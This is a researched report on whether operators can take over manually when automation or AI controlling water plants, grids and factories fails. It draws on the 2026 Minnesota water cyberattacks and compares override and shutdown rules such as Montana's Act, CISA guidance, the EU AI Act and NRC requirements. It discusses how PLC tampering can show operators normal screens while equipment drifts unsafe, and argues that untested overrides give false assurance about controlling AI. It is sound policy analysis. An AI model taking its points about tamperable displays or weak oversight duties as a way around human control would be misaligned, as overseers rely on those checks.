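Attackers disrupted the control technology of more than 30 Minnesota water systems on 26 and 27 July 2026. Braham is the clearest case in which they stopped a plant. According to IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'*, the city announced at 9:34 a.m. on 27 July that the plant was offline, and at 11:25 a.m. it blamed a cyberattack. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* dates the outage to 13 July, which is almost certainly wrong. CBS News reported that the city knew of at least four other communities with the same problem, which also fits the later date.

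*Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that Braham had only the water in its tower while the plant was down. The city asked residents to use as little as possible for a few hours. The tower usually holds enough for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. If it was full that morning, two hours of ordinary use would have drained only about 4% of it, and the crew could have taken ten times as long without the town running out. Braham's recovery is therefore good evidence that somebody could restart the plant, but it barely tested how fast they could do it.

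Accounts also differ on what the crew did. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that workers restored the flow after taking manual control of the pump. ASIS International reported that they isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Both could be true if someone ran the pump by hand while a colleague repaired the software. But if the plant recovered mainly because of the backup, the crew in Braham made a quick software repair rather than running the plant unaided, and they may never have needed to know how to run it without its controls.

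In the following days, the town disconnected its plant from the internet and its two public works employees began running it on site, according to Mayor Nate George in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). They could change the treatment only from inside the building. George was contrasting this with remote operation, so the staff may still have had automatic equipment. Even so, two people working 40 hours each can cover fewer than half of the 168 hours in a week. George said that hiring a third would strain the town's budget.

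### Cities that kept the water running

Maple Plain discovered its attack early on 27 July and switched to its existing contingency procedures. The mayor declared a local emergency that day. The City of Maple Plain (2026) said the declaration made it easier to coordinate resources and get outside help while staff maintained normal service and watched the system around the clock. The mayor ended the emergency on 29 July, and the city reported that drinking water service had never stopped. It has not described what its staff did by hand.

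In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the attack cut communications with two water towers and 14 lift stations, which pump sewage high enough to flow downhill again. CCX Media reported that the fault was limited to equipment that used a cellular connection, so crews had to take over only part of the network, which they did from Sunday night until Tuesday afternoon. The City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reported no effect on water levels or quality.

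If a crew needed half an hour for each site, including the drive, one crew would take eight hours to visit all 16 of Plymouth's sites, and four crews would take two. Eight hours might be fine for a water tower but too long for a lift station that fills with sewage during the morning rush. A city with capable staff could still fail to reach every site in time if it had too few crews.

### The rest of the country

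Utilities outside Minnesota were attacked too. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks since 27 July. The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run or monitor equipment such as pumps and valves. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

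McLaughlin reported that officials in Clayton County, Georgia, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed in the middle of the night. She also mentioned outages in Michigan and New Jersey. According to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026), an official in Michigan said that all nine affected systems there were operating "safely". Both accounts could be true, since a system can operate safely after a short outage.

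Federal descriptions of the damage also varied. On 30 July the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". By late August it had counted more than 100 targeted systems and reports from at least 12 states, but no significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Whether a night of boiling water counts as significant depends on the definition, but the notices show that at least some utilities failed to maintain their normal standard.

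The FBI and EPA listed the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each utility was affected, and advised utilities to practise it. This is the most direct official evidence that manual operation helped. But the agencies did not publish how many utilities could switch, or compare them with those that couldn't, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

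### When the screen looks normal

The operators in these attacks mostly knew something was wrong because they had lost contact with their equipment. Attackers can also leave the displays working but make them misleading. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) quotes a CISA advisory of 22 July warning that Iranian hackers had tampered with controllers so that equipment could enter an unsafe condition without alerting the operators. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described operators seeing normal displays and no alarms.

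False readings on a control screen can make a manual override useless. If the screen shows a tank at 70% when it is really at 95% and filling, the operator has no reason to take over. If she takes over anyway but still relies on the screen, she may start another pump and make the tank overflow. She needs a reading that doesn't pass through the controller, such as a mechanical gauge on the tank, and she should regularly compare it with the screen.

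People can sometimes catch this kind of tampering. In the July attacks, at least one organisation noticed discrepancies across several sites and reported altered controller programs to the FBI. A town with one plant has no other sites to compare.

US intelligence officials suspected Iran of the Minnesota attacks, but the government had not confirmed this by mid-August. Whoever was responsible, the operators had to decide which of their readings they could still trust.

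### What "manual" meant in Minot

Four months before the Minnesota attacks, Minot, North Dakota, had a longer interruption with less visible effect. On 14 March 2026, staff at the city's water treatment plant found a ransom note on a server. They unplugged the server and worked manually for about 16 hours. According to a city document summarised in Minot Daily News' *City water treatment plant targeted by ransomware* (2026), this meant checking gauges on site more often. The plant and the rest of the water system kept running.

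The server ran the plant's SCADA software, which a city spokeswoman compared to a dashboard. She told StateScoop (*Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack*) that staff usually read the gauges by hand and just had to do it more often, so the fallback was already part of their normal job. Nothing in the city's account suggests that they had to work pumps or valves by hand. Minot's success is therefore good evidence that people can replace a dashboard, but weak evidence that they can replace automatic control.

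Minot also had time and staff. Its water system has reservoirs and elevated tanks, and its plant runs around the clock, according to DysruptionHub's *Minot water plant ransomware incident forces manual operations in North Dakota* (2026). The city wrote that it achieved its two goals of keeping the water safe and maintaining the pressure in its storage facilities, according to The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack*. The city manager still regretted not calling senior officials together sooner.

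Minot's plant also supplies several other communities through a regional network, which ran without its central software for longer, but not by hand. The network had cut its data link to the city as a precaution. According to the minutes of the NAWS Authority (2026), which represents those communities, the network's SCADA stayed offline until 17 March while local controllers kept the equipment at preset targets. This worked well, although the controllers could not coordinate to get the best performance from the whole network. Automation that keeps working when the central software fails can give people time, but it may also leave them with very little to do.

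Arkansas City, Kansas, switched its water plant to manual after an attack on the plant's main server on 22 September 2024. The city manager called the switch a precaution in the Cowley Post's *Cybersecurity incident Sunday at AC water treatment plant prompts precautions*. According to a follow-up in the Cowley Post, backup systems and manual controls both helped keep the water flowing. We don't know how much the backups did, so it is hard to say how well the crew could have managed without them.

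### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

Unlike a water utility with a water tower, a power company has no reserve to keep customers supplied when a breaker opens. On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack on three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers. McLaughlin counts it as the first in a series of Russian attacks on the country's grid. The distributors could not restore power from their control rooms, so they sent technicians to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and customers had power again within about six hours.

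The eight American organisations that FERC studied planned to restore their grids in much the same way, and Ukraine's recovery is evidence that the method can work in a real emergency. Power returned there, but two months later US officials reported that all three distributors were still operating under constraints.

The technicians had a simpler job than they would have had in the scenario NATF worried about, a total loss of control software across several regions for days. They were reconnecting parts of a local network to a national grid that was still running, so they didn't have to balance the country's supply and demand. They also had breakers they could close by hand. A utility that had replaced such breakers with equipment that only accepts remote commands could not have done the same, however well it trained its staff.

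### Retired workers at Norsk Hydro

On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the computer network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company reported that its smelters kept production close to normal with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into long shapes for buildings and vehicles ran at about half capacity in the first days, and the recovery took weeks.

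This difference partly reflects how well each process tolerates interruption. A smelter that loses power for several hours can be ruined as the metal solidifies, so the company had a strong reason to keep it going. A press can safely stand idle, so stopping it is an option, though an expensive one. The smelters also kept their power and some of their automatic controls, so their crews were not making aluminium entirely by hand.

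Norsk Hydro also provides the most direct evidence that veterans can help. The BBC reported in June 2019 that some long-retired workers had returned to help colleagues run production lines the old way, although many other lines had to stop. This fits Bainbridge's concern that automated plants depend on people who learned the work before automation. But the evidence is anecdotal, since nobody compared lines that had such help with similar lines that didn't. Some of the veterans' most useful knowledge may also have been about managing orders on paper rather than controlling machines.

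A company also can't count on retired workers in general, because they may be ill or abroad when the software fails.

### What the successful takeovers had in common

The cases differ most in how long people could wait before customers noticed a problem.

| Case | Process | Hand controls present | Buffer | Staff | Time without normal controls | Service kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, 2026 | Well and water treatment | Yes, according to McLaughlin | Tower, usually two days' supply | Two public works employees | Plant offline for just under two hours, then run on site for days | Yes, with a request to save water |
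| Maple Plain, 2026 | Water and wastewater | Contingency procedures; details not public | Not reported | Plant staff; number not reported | Up to two days | Yes |
| Plymouth, 2026 | Two water towers and 14 lift stations | Yes | Water in the towers | Public works crews; number not reported | About a day and a half | Yes |
| Minot, 2026 | Water treatment | Gauges on site; use of other controls not reported | Reservoirs and elevated tanks | Plant staffed around the clock | About 16 hours | Yes |
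| Arkansas City, 2024 | Water treatment | Yes, alongside backup systems | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Electricity distribution | Breakers at substations | None | Technicians sent to substations | Up to six hours for customers; months for the distributors | No, but restored the same day |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Aluminium smelting and shaping | On some production lines | Not reported | Existing staff and some retired workers | Weeks | Smelters close to normal; shaping about half at first |

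Storage explains much of the contrast between water and electricity. The crews in Braham and Ukraine both needed a few hours to restore normal supply, but people in Braham still had water during that time, while people in Ukraine had no power. A manager would learn more about the crews by comparing how long each took with how long it had before customers lost service. The outcomes alone might lead her to conclude that Braham had the better crew.

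The equipment had also survived. In Braham, the attackers shut down the controls but did no physical damage, so the crew had a working pump to restart. The Ukrainian technicians still had working breakers. Manual skill would have been of little use if the attackers had destroyed the pump or the breakers.

Staff who did the work by hand seem to have already known how, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about storage or surviving equipment. Minot's staff read the gauges routinely, and Norsk Hydro had veteran workers. In the other cases, the main evidence that staff knew the work is that the manual takeover succeeded. None of the organisations published how often its crews had practised beforehand or how many crew members had joined after automation.

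Some operators avoid the problem by automating less. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote monitoring and control out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. This is less convenient, but his daily work keeps him in practice at running the system without remote control.

### How far the good record can be trusted

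Most of these plants ran on fairly simple automation. An operator who sees that a water tower is low can start a pump and watch the level rise, and she usually has plenty of time to correct a mistake. That is very different from controlling a chemical reactor, where temperature, pressure and flow all affect one another, or a system too fast or complex to run by hand. A water plant's record therefore isn't evidence that an operator could take over from an AI that continually adjusts hundreds of settings.

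Even if a plant has run manually with success, its staff may not have the same skills in ten years. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, noted that many cities have an ageing workforce and must compete for engineering talent.

The public record may also leave out failures. Minnesota named only four of the roughly 30 affected systems and classed the others as "nonpublic", according to WNOV (2026). The FBI and EPA mentioned flooding and lost pressure without saying where they happened. Cities have security reasons for withholding details, but they also have an interest in reassuring residents, so a press release is more likely to mention that the water stayed safe than that a crew struggled to run the system by hand.

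A long failure of the water supply would be hard to hide, because residents would notice dry taps. Stengle and Tucker reported that by 30 July no Minnesota community was still asking people to change how they used drinking water. The state called a system "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not it interrupted service. Operators at many of the unnamed systems may therefore have had nothing to take over by hand. Smaller failures, such as a tower that nearly emptied or a pump that only an outside contractor could start, are easier to miss.

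The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) notes that 81% of US community water systems are small, serving 3,300 people or fewer, but together they supply only 7% of customers. Because most water systems are not connected to one another, a failed switch to manual control in one town usually leaves its neighbours unaffected. This limits the harm, but it also means that a town could discover that its manual override doesn't work in practice without anyone elsewhere learning from it.

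## Do the rules require capable operators or only a working switch?

The organisations that took manual control after cyberattacks have not published how often their crews had practised. Rules about overrides can require by law a device, a written plan, practice or demonstrated performance. At a pump station, the device is a local switch that works when the control software doesn't, and the plan lists who will drive out to use it. Practice means that someone periodically drives out and starts the pump. Demonstrated performance means that an examiner passes or fails them on whether they start it before the tank runs dry.

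An inspector can check a switch or a document in an afternoon. Checking whether operators are capable takes instructors, time away from normal shifts and sometimes a simulator. Most recent rules and advice on AI call for a device or a plan but are vague about the operators. Older rules for ships, airliners and nuclear reactors are more specific about operators.

### Montana dropped its shutdown duty

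Montana came close to requiring a usable override for AI in critical infrastructure. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) mainly to protect the right to own and use computers, but it also covered critical facilities controlled by AI, such as power plants and water systems. Anyone deploying AI in such a facility would have had to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".

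The deployer would also have needed a fallback mechanism and a plan for continuing to run the facility without the AI, and would have had to review this policy every year and test it. The bill covered unaided operation as well as stopping, which few rules on AI do. But it set no time limit, and it didn't specify who had to take part in the test or what counted as passing, so a company could perhaps have tested its policy just by discussing it in a meeting.

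Legislators removed all of these duties before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only that the deployer develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. NIST's framework includes mechanisms for deactivating an AI system. A company has to consider that advice, but the Act doesn't require it to build a shutdown mechanism, test a fallback or keep anyone able to run the plant.

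The final Act also covers fewer systems. The original duty applied to any machine-learning system that controlled a critical facility. The Act applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which it doesn't define. It also exempts AI intended for narrow procedural tasks. A company might argue that the Act doesn't cover an AI that constantly adjusts pump speeds, even though its operators could lose their skills just as easily.

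The shutdown duty was removed from the bill, although some reports say it survived. The section now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only the development of a risk management policy. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) also reported that legislators had amended the shutdown requirement out. A formatting error may have caused the confusion. The title on the last page of the final bill includes the words "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy", probably because that copy lost the strikethrough on the old wording.

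The amendment may also make it harder to impose a shutdown duty later. The Act lets state and local government restrict lawful computing only where necessary for a compelling public interest. The original bill listed returning AI-controlled infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the final Act lists developing a risk management policy instead. The list isn't exhaustive, so an agency could still argue that human control qualifies, but it would have to do so without explicit support in the Act.

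### What the security agencies advise

Nine security agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries gave more attention to operators' skill in their joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and that operators may miss a danger because the AI did not detect it.

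The agencies ask for a fallback to "traditional automation or manual" control for every process that uses AI. Operators should decide in advance how bad the AI's output has to be before they switch back to a system without it, and their emergency procedures should cover bypassing it. The agencies also want companies to limit AI's control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

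The agencies are much less specific about practice. They suggest training staff to maintain their "operational competencies" and to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. This is useful because an operator who regularly compares the AI's output with a gauge keeps using some of her diagnostic skill. But the agencies set no schedule for running the plant without AI, no time limit for taking over and no standard that staff must reach. Their detailed advice on testing covers the AI system rather than its operators.

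The agencies also expect human oversight to keep people trained for emergencies. Mitchell and colleagues claim the opposite, that overseeing AI makes people worse at it. Neither group has tested its claim on plant operators. The agencies are more likely to be right when operators make the decisions and the AI only advises them than when operators approve one AI decision after another.

Falling back to traditional automation also changes which skills a plant needs. Such automation may be a sensible backup for an AI, but a utility that relies on it could follow this part of the guidance without employing anyone who can operate the valves by hand.

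CISA launched a programme called CI Fortify on 5 May 2026 to address attacks on infrastructure more generally, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026). It asks operators to plan for a crisis in which they can't depend on phone lines, the internet or suppliers, and attackers already have some access to their OT. Cybersecurity Dive reported that operators should be able to cut their vital systems off from other networks and run them in isolation "for weeks to months". They should also practise switching to manual operation in case isolation fails.

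Isolation could well fail to protect a plant. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that attackers often get in well before anyone responds to a crisis. Disconnecting the plant then leaves the intruder's changes inside it.

In *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the law firm Crowell interprets CISA as asking for tabletop exercises and drills as well as written plans. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an emergency without touching the equipment. This can expose a missing phone number or an impossible staffing plan, but it doesn't show whether staff can still start a pump.

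On 28 July, the day after the attack on Braham, the agencies published a more detailed guide to isolation. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warned that disconnecting vital systems is likely to trigger manual processes, and that organisations must consider how to work manually for an extended period. Operators should first find out what their most critical customers need and set a minimum service target in units such as megawatts or gallons a day. They should then test their isolation plans regularly. The agencies recommend isolating all vital systems in the test, because isolating only some may not reveal every dependency.

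A full isolation test would be valuable, but a plant's staff could pass it without any manual skill. Disconnecting a plant from outside networks can leave its local automation running, as happened in the regional water network around Minot. To test manual skill, a utility would also have to take some equipment off automatic control and have its staff run it.

Both the AI guidance and CI Fortify are advice, so a utility that ignores them breaks no rule. CISA has started pilot assessments of how well participating operators could work in isolation, which could become something closer to a performance test. CISA's regional offices, which are to support the assessments, have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA had approval to hire 329 people, and the regional teams were a high priority.

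### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk AI includes systems used as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

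These people must be competent to oversee the AI, but they may not need to be able to do its work. An overseer could be excellent at recognising bad recommendations and still be unable to run the pumps for a night without any. The Act doesn't specify how often overseers must practise or require them to be tested on taking over. It also describes a stop button or similar procedure that halts the AI in a safe state, although a power grid has no useful safe state.

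The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Ships, airliners and reactors

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires ships' crews to practise taking over the steering in an emergency drill at least once every three months (chapter V, regulation 26, as reproduced by the Nippon Foundation). During the drill, someone controls the rudder directly from the steering machinery compartment while the crew practise communicating between there and the bridge. They also operate the alternative power supply, if there is one, and record the date and details of the drill.

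The United States enforces this when ships arrive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, no vessel may enter US waters unless its crew did the drill in the previous 48 hours or does it at least once every three months. Either way, the crew must have logged it.

A drill can reveal a broken control, a dead telephone line or a crew member who doesn't know what to do. But the rule sets no pass mark. A crew that takes 20 minutes to gain control of the rudder has still met the requirement, even if the ship would have run aground in ten. The three-month interval also applies to the ship rather than to each officer, so an officer on a two-month contract could join after one drill and leave before the next.

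Recent-experience rules apply to each airline pilot individually. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, though some or all of them can be in an approved simulator. European rules are similar. A pilot who falls short has to regain recent experience before flying passengers again.

Counting landings makes the rule easy to enforce, but a pilot can use the autopilot for most of each flight and still comply. The rule therefore gives little assurance that pilots can navigate or find faults, which were the weak points of the airline pilots that Casner and colleagues tested. Airlines must also give their pilots regular proficiency checks, which pilots can fail. Those checks can cover more than landings, but they protect only the skills that examiners choose to test.

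The strictest of these regimes covers people who run nuclear reactors in the United States. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, as it stood in August 2026, each licensed operator must pass an operating test every year, as well as written examinations. The operating test can include handling the controls between shutdown and a set power level, interpreting alarms and controlling the reactor in an emergency. If an operator fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the industry, may require retraining before the operator returns to licensed duties.

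The regulations also list 27 operations for operators to practise, where they apply to the plant. Twelve are due every year, including starting up the reactor, controlling the feedwater by hand and responding to a loss of coolant. The other 15 are due every two years, including responding to the failure of an automatic system that affects the chain reaction. Operators can practise on a simulator.

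A plant can replace this list with a training programme based on a systematic analysis of the job, if the NRC approves it, so some US operators may not practise all 27. Senior operators also get credit for directing an operation while someone else works the controls. But the annual test applies under either kind of programme.

Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming their duties. The quarterly minimum has the same weakness as counting landings, because an operator could spend every shift watching a reactor that needs no correction. The annual test can detect a loss of skill even in operators who meet the minimum.

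The rules and advice differ most in what they leave untested.

| Rule or advice | Legal force | Most it asks for | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's Act, as passed | Binding | A plan | Whether anyone can switch off the AI or run the facility without it |
| Montana's bill, as introduced | Never in force | A device and a plan, with an unspecified test | How quickly and how well people could take over |
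| EU AI Act | Binding, but not before December 2027 for high-risk AI | A device and competent overseers | Whether overseers could do the work without the AI |
| Guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary | A device, a plan and general training | Whether staff could run the plant by hand |
| CI Fortify | Voluntary | A device, a plan and practice | What standard staff reach by hand, and for how long |
| Emergency steering drills | Binding | Practice every three months | How quickly the crew gains control |
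| Recent-experience rules for US airline pilots | Binding | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Navigation and fault-finding, unless proficiency checks cover them |
| Requalification of US reactor operators | Binding | Demonstrated performance every year | Tasks outside that year's sample |

A small town can't copy the nuclear system. Braham has two public works employees, and sending one away for a week of simulator training would leave the other to run everything. The nuclear rules also benefit from an industry with few plants, large budgets and a regulator that licenses each operator. A rule for small utilities could still require something cheaper than a simulator, such as one timed pump start from the local controls each year. Requiring such drills would not guarantee that they preserve skill.

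### Time required and time available

An operator can pass a general test and still be too slow in a particular emergency. The NRC therefore has a method for deciding when a plant may count on, or "credit", a manual action in its safety case. The operators must be able to finish the action in the time available, with some margin.

Kolaczkowski (2007) set out the method for fires in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NRC report NUREG-1852). A fire can damage the cables the control room uses to operate the plant, so operators may have to go out and work the equipment themselves. They aim to reach and maintain hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot. Repairs don't count as manual actions, so restoring control software from a backup, as Braham's crew may have done, would not qualify.

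The time available ends when the action can no longer prevent the harm. The time required includes noticing the problem, working out what it is, getting to the equipment and operating it. An action is feasible if the time required fits within the time available. It is reliable if it would still fit with a slower crew or worse conditions than in the demonstration. The margin between the two times allows for this. The method also considers whether the equipment and instruments would survive the fire, whether people could reach and talk to each other, and whether enough trained staff would be available. It therefore covers most of the six conditions for a usable override.

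Suppose a fire leaves the crew 30 minutes to open a valve.

| Step | When the plant first tested it | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Diagnosis | 8 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Travel | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Action | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Total | 25 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Margin | 5 minutes | None; 2 minutes too late |

The override no longer works, even though the valve, its handwheel and the written procedure haven't changed. A drill in which an instructor told the crew to open the valve wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would still reach the valve in six minutes and open it in seven. Diagnosis is the step most likely to slow down, since thinking skills usually fade before physical ones.

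Even with the original five-minute margin, about 5% of crews would miss the 30-minute limit if they took 25 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the average rose to 32 minutes with the same spread, about 75% would miss it.

A plant can sometimes avoid the slow step, diagnosis, by making an action preventive. The NRC's method distinguishes preventive actions, which operators take on entering the fire procedure without further diagnosis, from reactive ones, which they take after something goes wrong with the plant. If opening the valve were a preventive action, the crew could finish in 17 minutes. They would sometimes open it unnecessarily, so this works only where doing so causes little harm.

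The NRC applies the same comparison to digital control systems. A reactor may have several duplicate safety channels, but if they run the same software, a single error could disable all of them. The plant may then want to rely on its operators. NRC (2014), now part of the *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, gives guidance on when a plant may do so. The plant first analyses the times on paper and checks them. It then has crews carry out the actions in a realistic simulation, and later monitors whether they can still perform them.

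That last step matters most for skill fade. NRC reviewers also look at modifications that change what operators do or how long they have to do it, such as replacing an automatic action with a manual one. But skill can fade without any modification, and a regulator who waited for one would miss the decline, so the plant has to keep timing its crews. *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), an American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard, covers tracking these times as well as calculating and validating them.

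The method still depends on anticipating the right emergency. Before the loss of Air France 447, aviation regulators had relied on pilots to quickly identify a loss of airspeed readings. A timed demonstration would have been better evidence, but only if the crew didn't know about the failure in advance.

### Can a weak duty do harm?

A duty to provide an override can do harm if nobody is able to use it, as Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He concluded that such policies can legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a human overseer reassures the public without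 fixing the problem.

Suppose a town council would refuse to let an AI run its waterworks alone, but agrees once the supplier promises that an operator can always take over. If none of the town's operators could do so, the promise has led the council to accept a risk it would otherwise have rejected, and the town is less safe than it would have been with no override and no AI.

Green wanted government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to show evidence that people could oversee it as proposed. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the agencies' case. Like the NRC's approach, his proposal requires evidence that people can do the job before anyone relies on them.

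Green's evidence doesn't transfer fully to pumps and breakers. He focused mainly on officials who judge an algorithm's recommendations, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An official may never learn whether her judgement was better than the algorithm's, whereas an operator who starts a pump can watch the water level rise. Ukraine's technicians restored the power by hand. Green's finding that people are often poor overseers therefore doesn't show that operators can't take over. But his point about false reassurance applies to any untested override.

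The person at the controls may also be blamed for something they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that in a highly automated system, the human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

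Her examples include Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At Three Mile Island, a light indicated that a valve had been sent the signal to close. Operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. Blaming the operators alone would have left the misleading light in place for the next crew.

A rule that only names a human overseer makes that person an obvious one to blame after an accident. The EU AI Act partly counters this by making the organisation responsible for choosing a competent overseer and giving them authority. Courts don't always put all the blame on the operator either. Air France and Airbus were convicted in 2026, though almost 17 years after the crash.

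A good reply to Green and Elish is that even a weak duty can preserve the control path, which is often the slowest and most expensive part of an override to replace. A utility that has kept its handwheels and local switches can retrain its crew in weeks or months, while one that has removed them must first redesign and rebuild its equipment. On this view, Montana's original shutdown duty would have been worth having even if no operator had practised for years.

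The reply is strongest when everyone knows how little the duty guarantees. The harm Green describes comes from counting the override as a safeguard before anyone has shown it works. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once a decade, and its supplier claims that operators will catch 90% of these errors. The regulator would expect an accident once a century. If the operators couldn't catch any, accidents would happen once a decade, and the regulator might have approved the system because it believed the claim.

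A regulator can avoid this by requiring the utility to keep the manual controls working, but judging the AI as if no one could stop it until the crew has successfully taken over within the time available. The utility would then have a financial reason to train its crew, since a successful demonstration might let it avoid buying another safeguard.

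## What training, rotation and drills keep manual ability alive?

A crew has to practise before it can show that it can take over in time. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers found that idea laughable, she wrote, they had to provide simulator practice instead.

### Hand control in every shift

Operators who run the real process by hand practise on the equipment they would use in an emergency. They may also find a seized valve or a failed local switch during routine operation, when it does little harm. Night crews and new recruits get the same practice as everyone else. An operator who has just run the process by hand also knows its state, so for a while she is better able to take over if the automation fails.

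A water plant could put one pump on local control for 20 minutes a shift so that operators can practise running it by hand. A chemical plant that runs close to its temperature limit may have no safe way to do this. Even where it is safe, operators who take over a plant that is running normally practise only keeping it steady. They don't practise finding faults, and thinking skills like fault-finding usually fade first.

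Operators need a simulator to practise manual skills, though not always an expensive one. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a highly realistic one. Simple pictures of a control panel can train people to recognise some faults, provided that the fault is visible once the readings have settled and it is acceptable to wait that long. If the clue is a change over time, such as a slowly falling pressure, trainees need a simulator that shows the readings changing.

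Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, and engineers may not know how a plant would behave in some of the faults they can predict. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to learn general strategies and to practise solving problems with the information they had. Instructors could also use rare faults that the trainees did not know about. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant for their intelligence.

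At a waterworks, a general strategy might be to stop the level from rising, read a gauge that doesn't depend on the controller, and then change one thing at a time. The 13 Airbus crews who lost their airspeed readings kept control in a similarly simple way, by holding the aircraft steady or descending.

Bainbridge offered all this as suggestions for discussion, and reported no plant that had tried hand control in every shift and measured the result.

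### Ten minutes back in control

The experiment closest to her first suggestion measured how well people monitor automation, which is slightly different. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers do three jobs at once in a flight simulation. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while watching an automated system that looked after the engines. The experiment ran for three 30-minute sessions, and the automation sometimes failed.

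In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to automation. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did the same. The remaining volunteers left the task automated throughout. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at noticing failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, the first two groups noticed significantly more failures than before.

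This is encouraging, because ten minutes is a small part of a shift and the second group's method requires manual work only from people who need it. But only about 40 minutes of the experiment remained after the manual period, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted until the next day. Parasuraman and colleagues also measured how well people monitored the automation, not how well they could do the task manually. There is some evidence that passing tasks back and forth between people and machines preserves manual skill, but Hilburn called it preliminary, and it came from simple control and monitoring tasks.

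### Half an hour with a simulated plant

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany tested manual skill more directly, in three experiments with 80 engineering students each. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste water plant. They had to set valves and heaters in the right order and at the right moment, within three or four minutes, while monitoring a tank's level.

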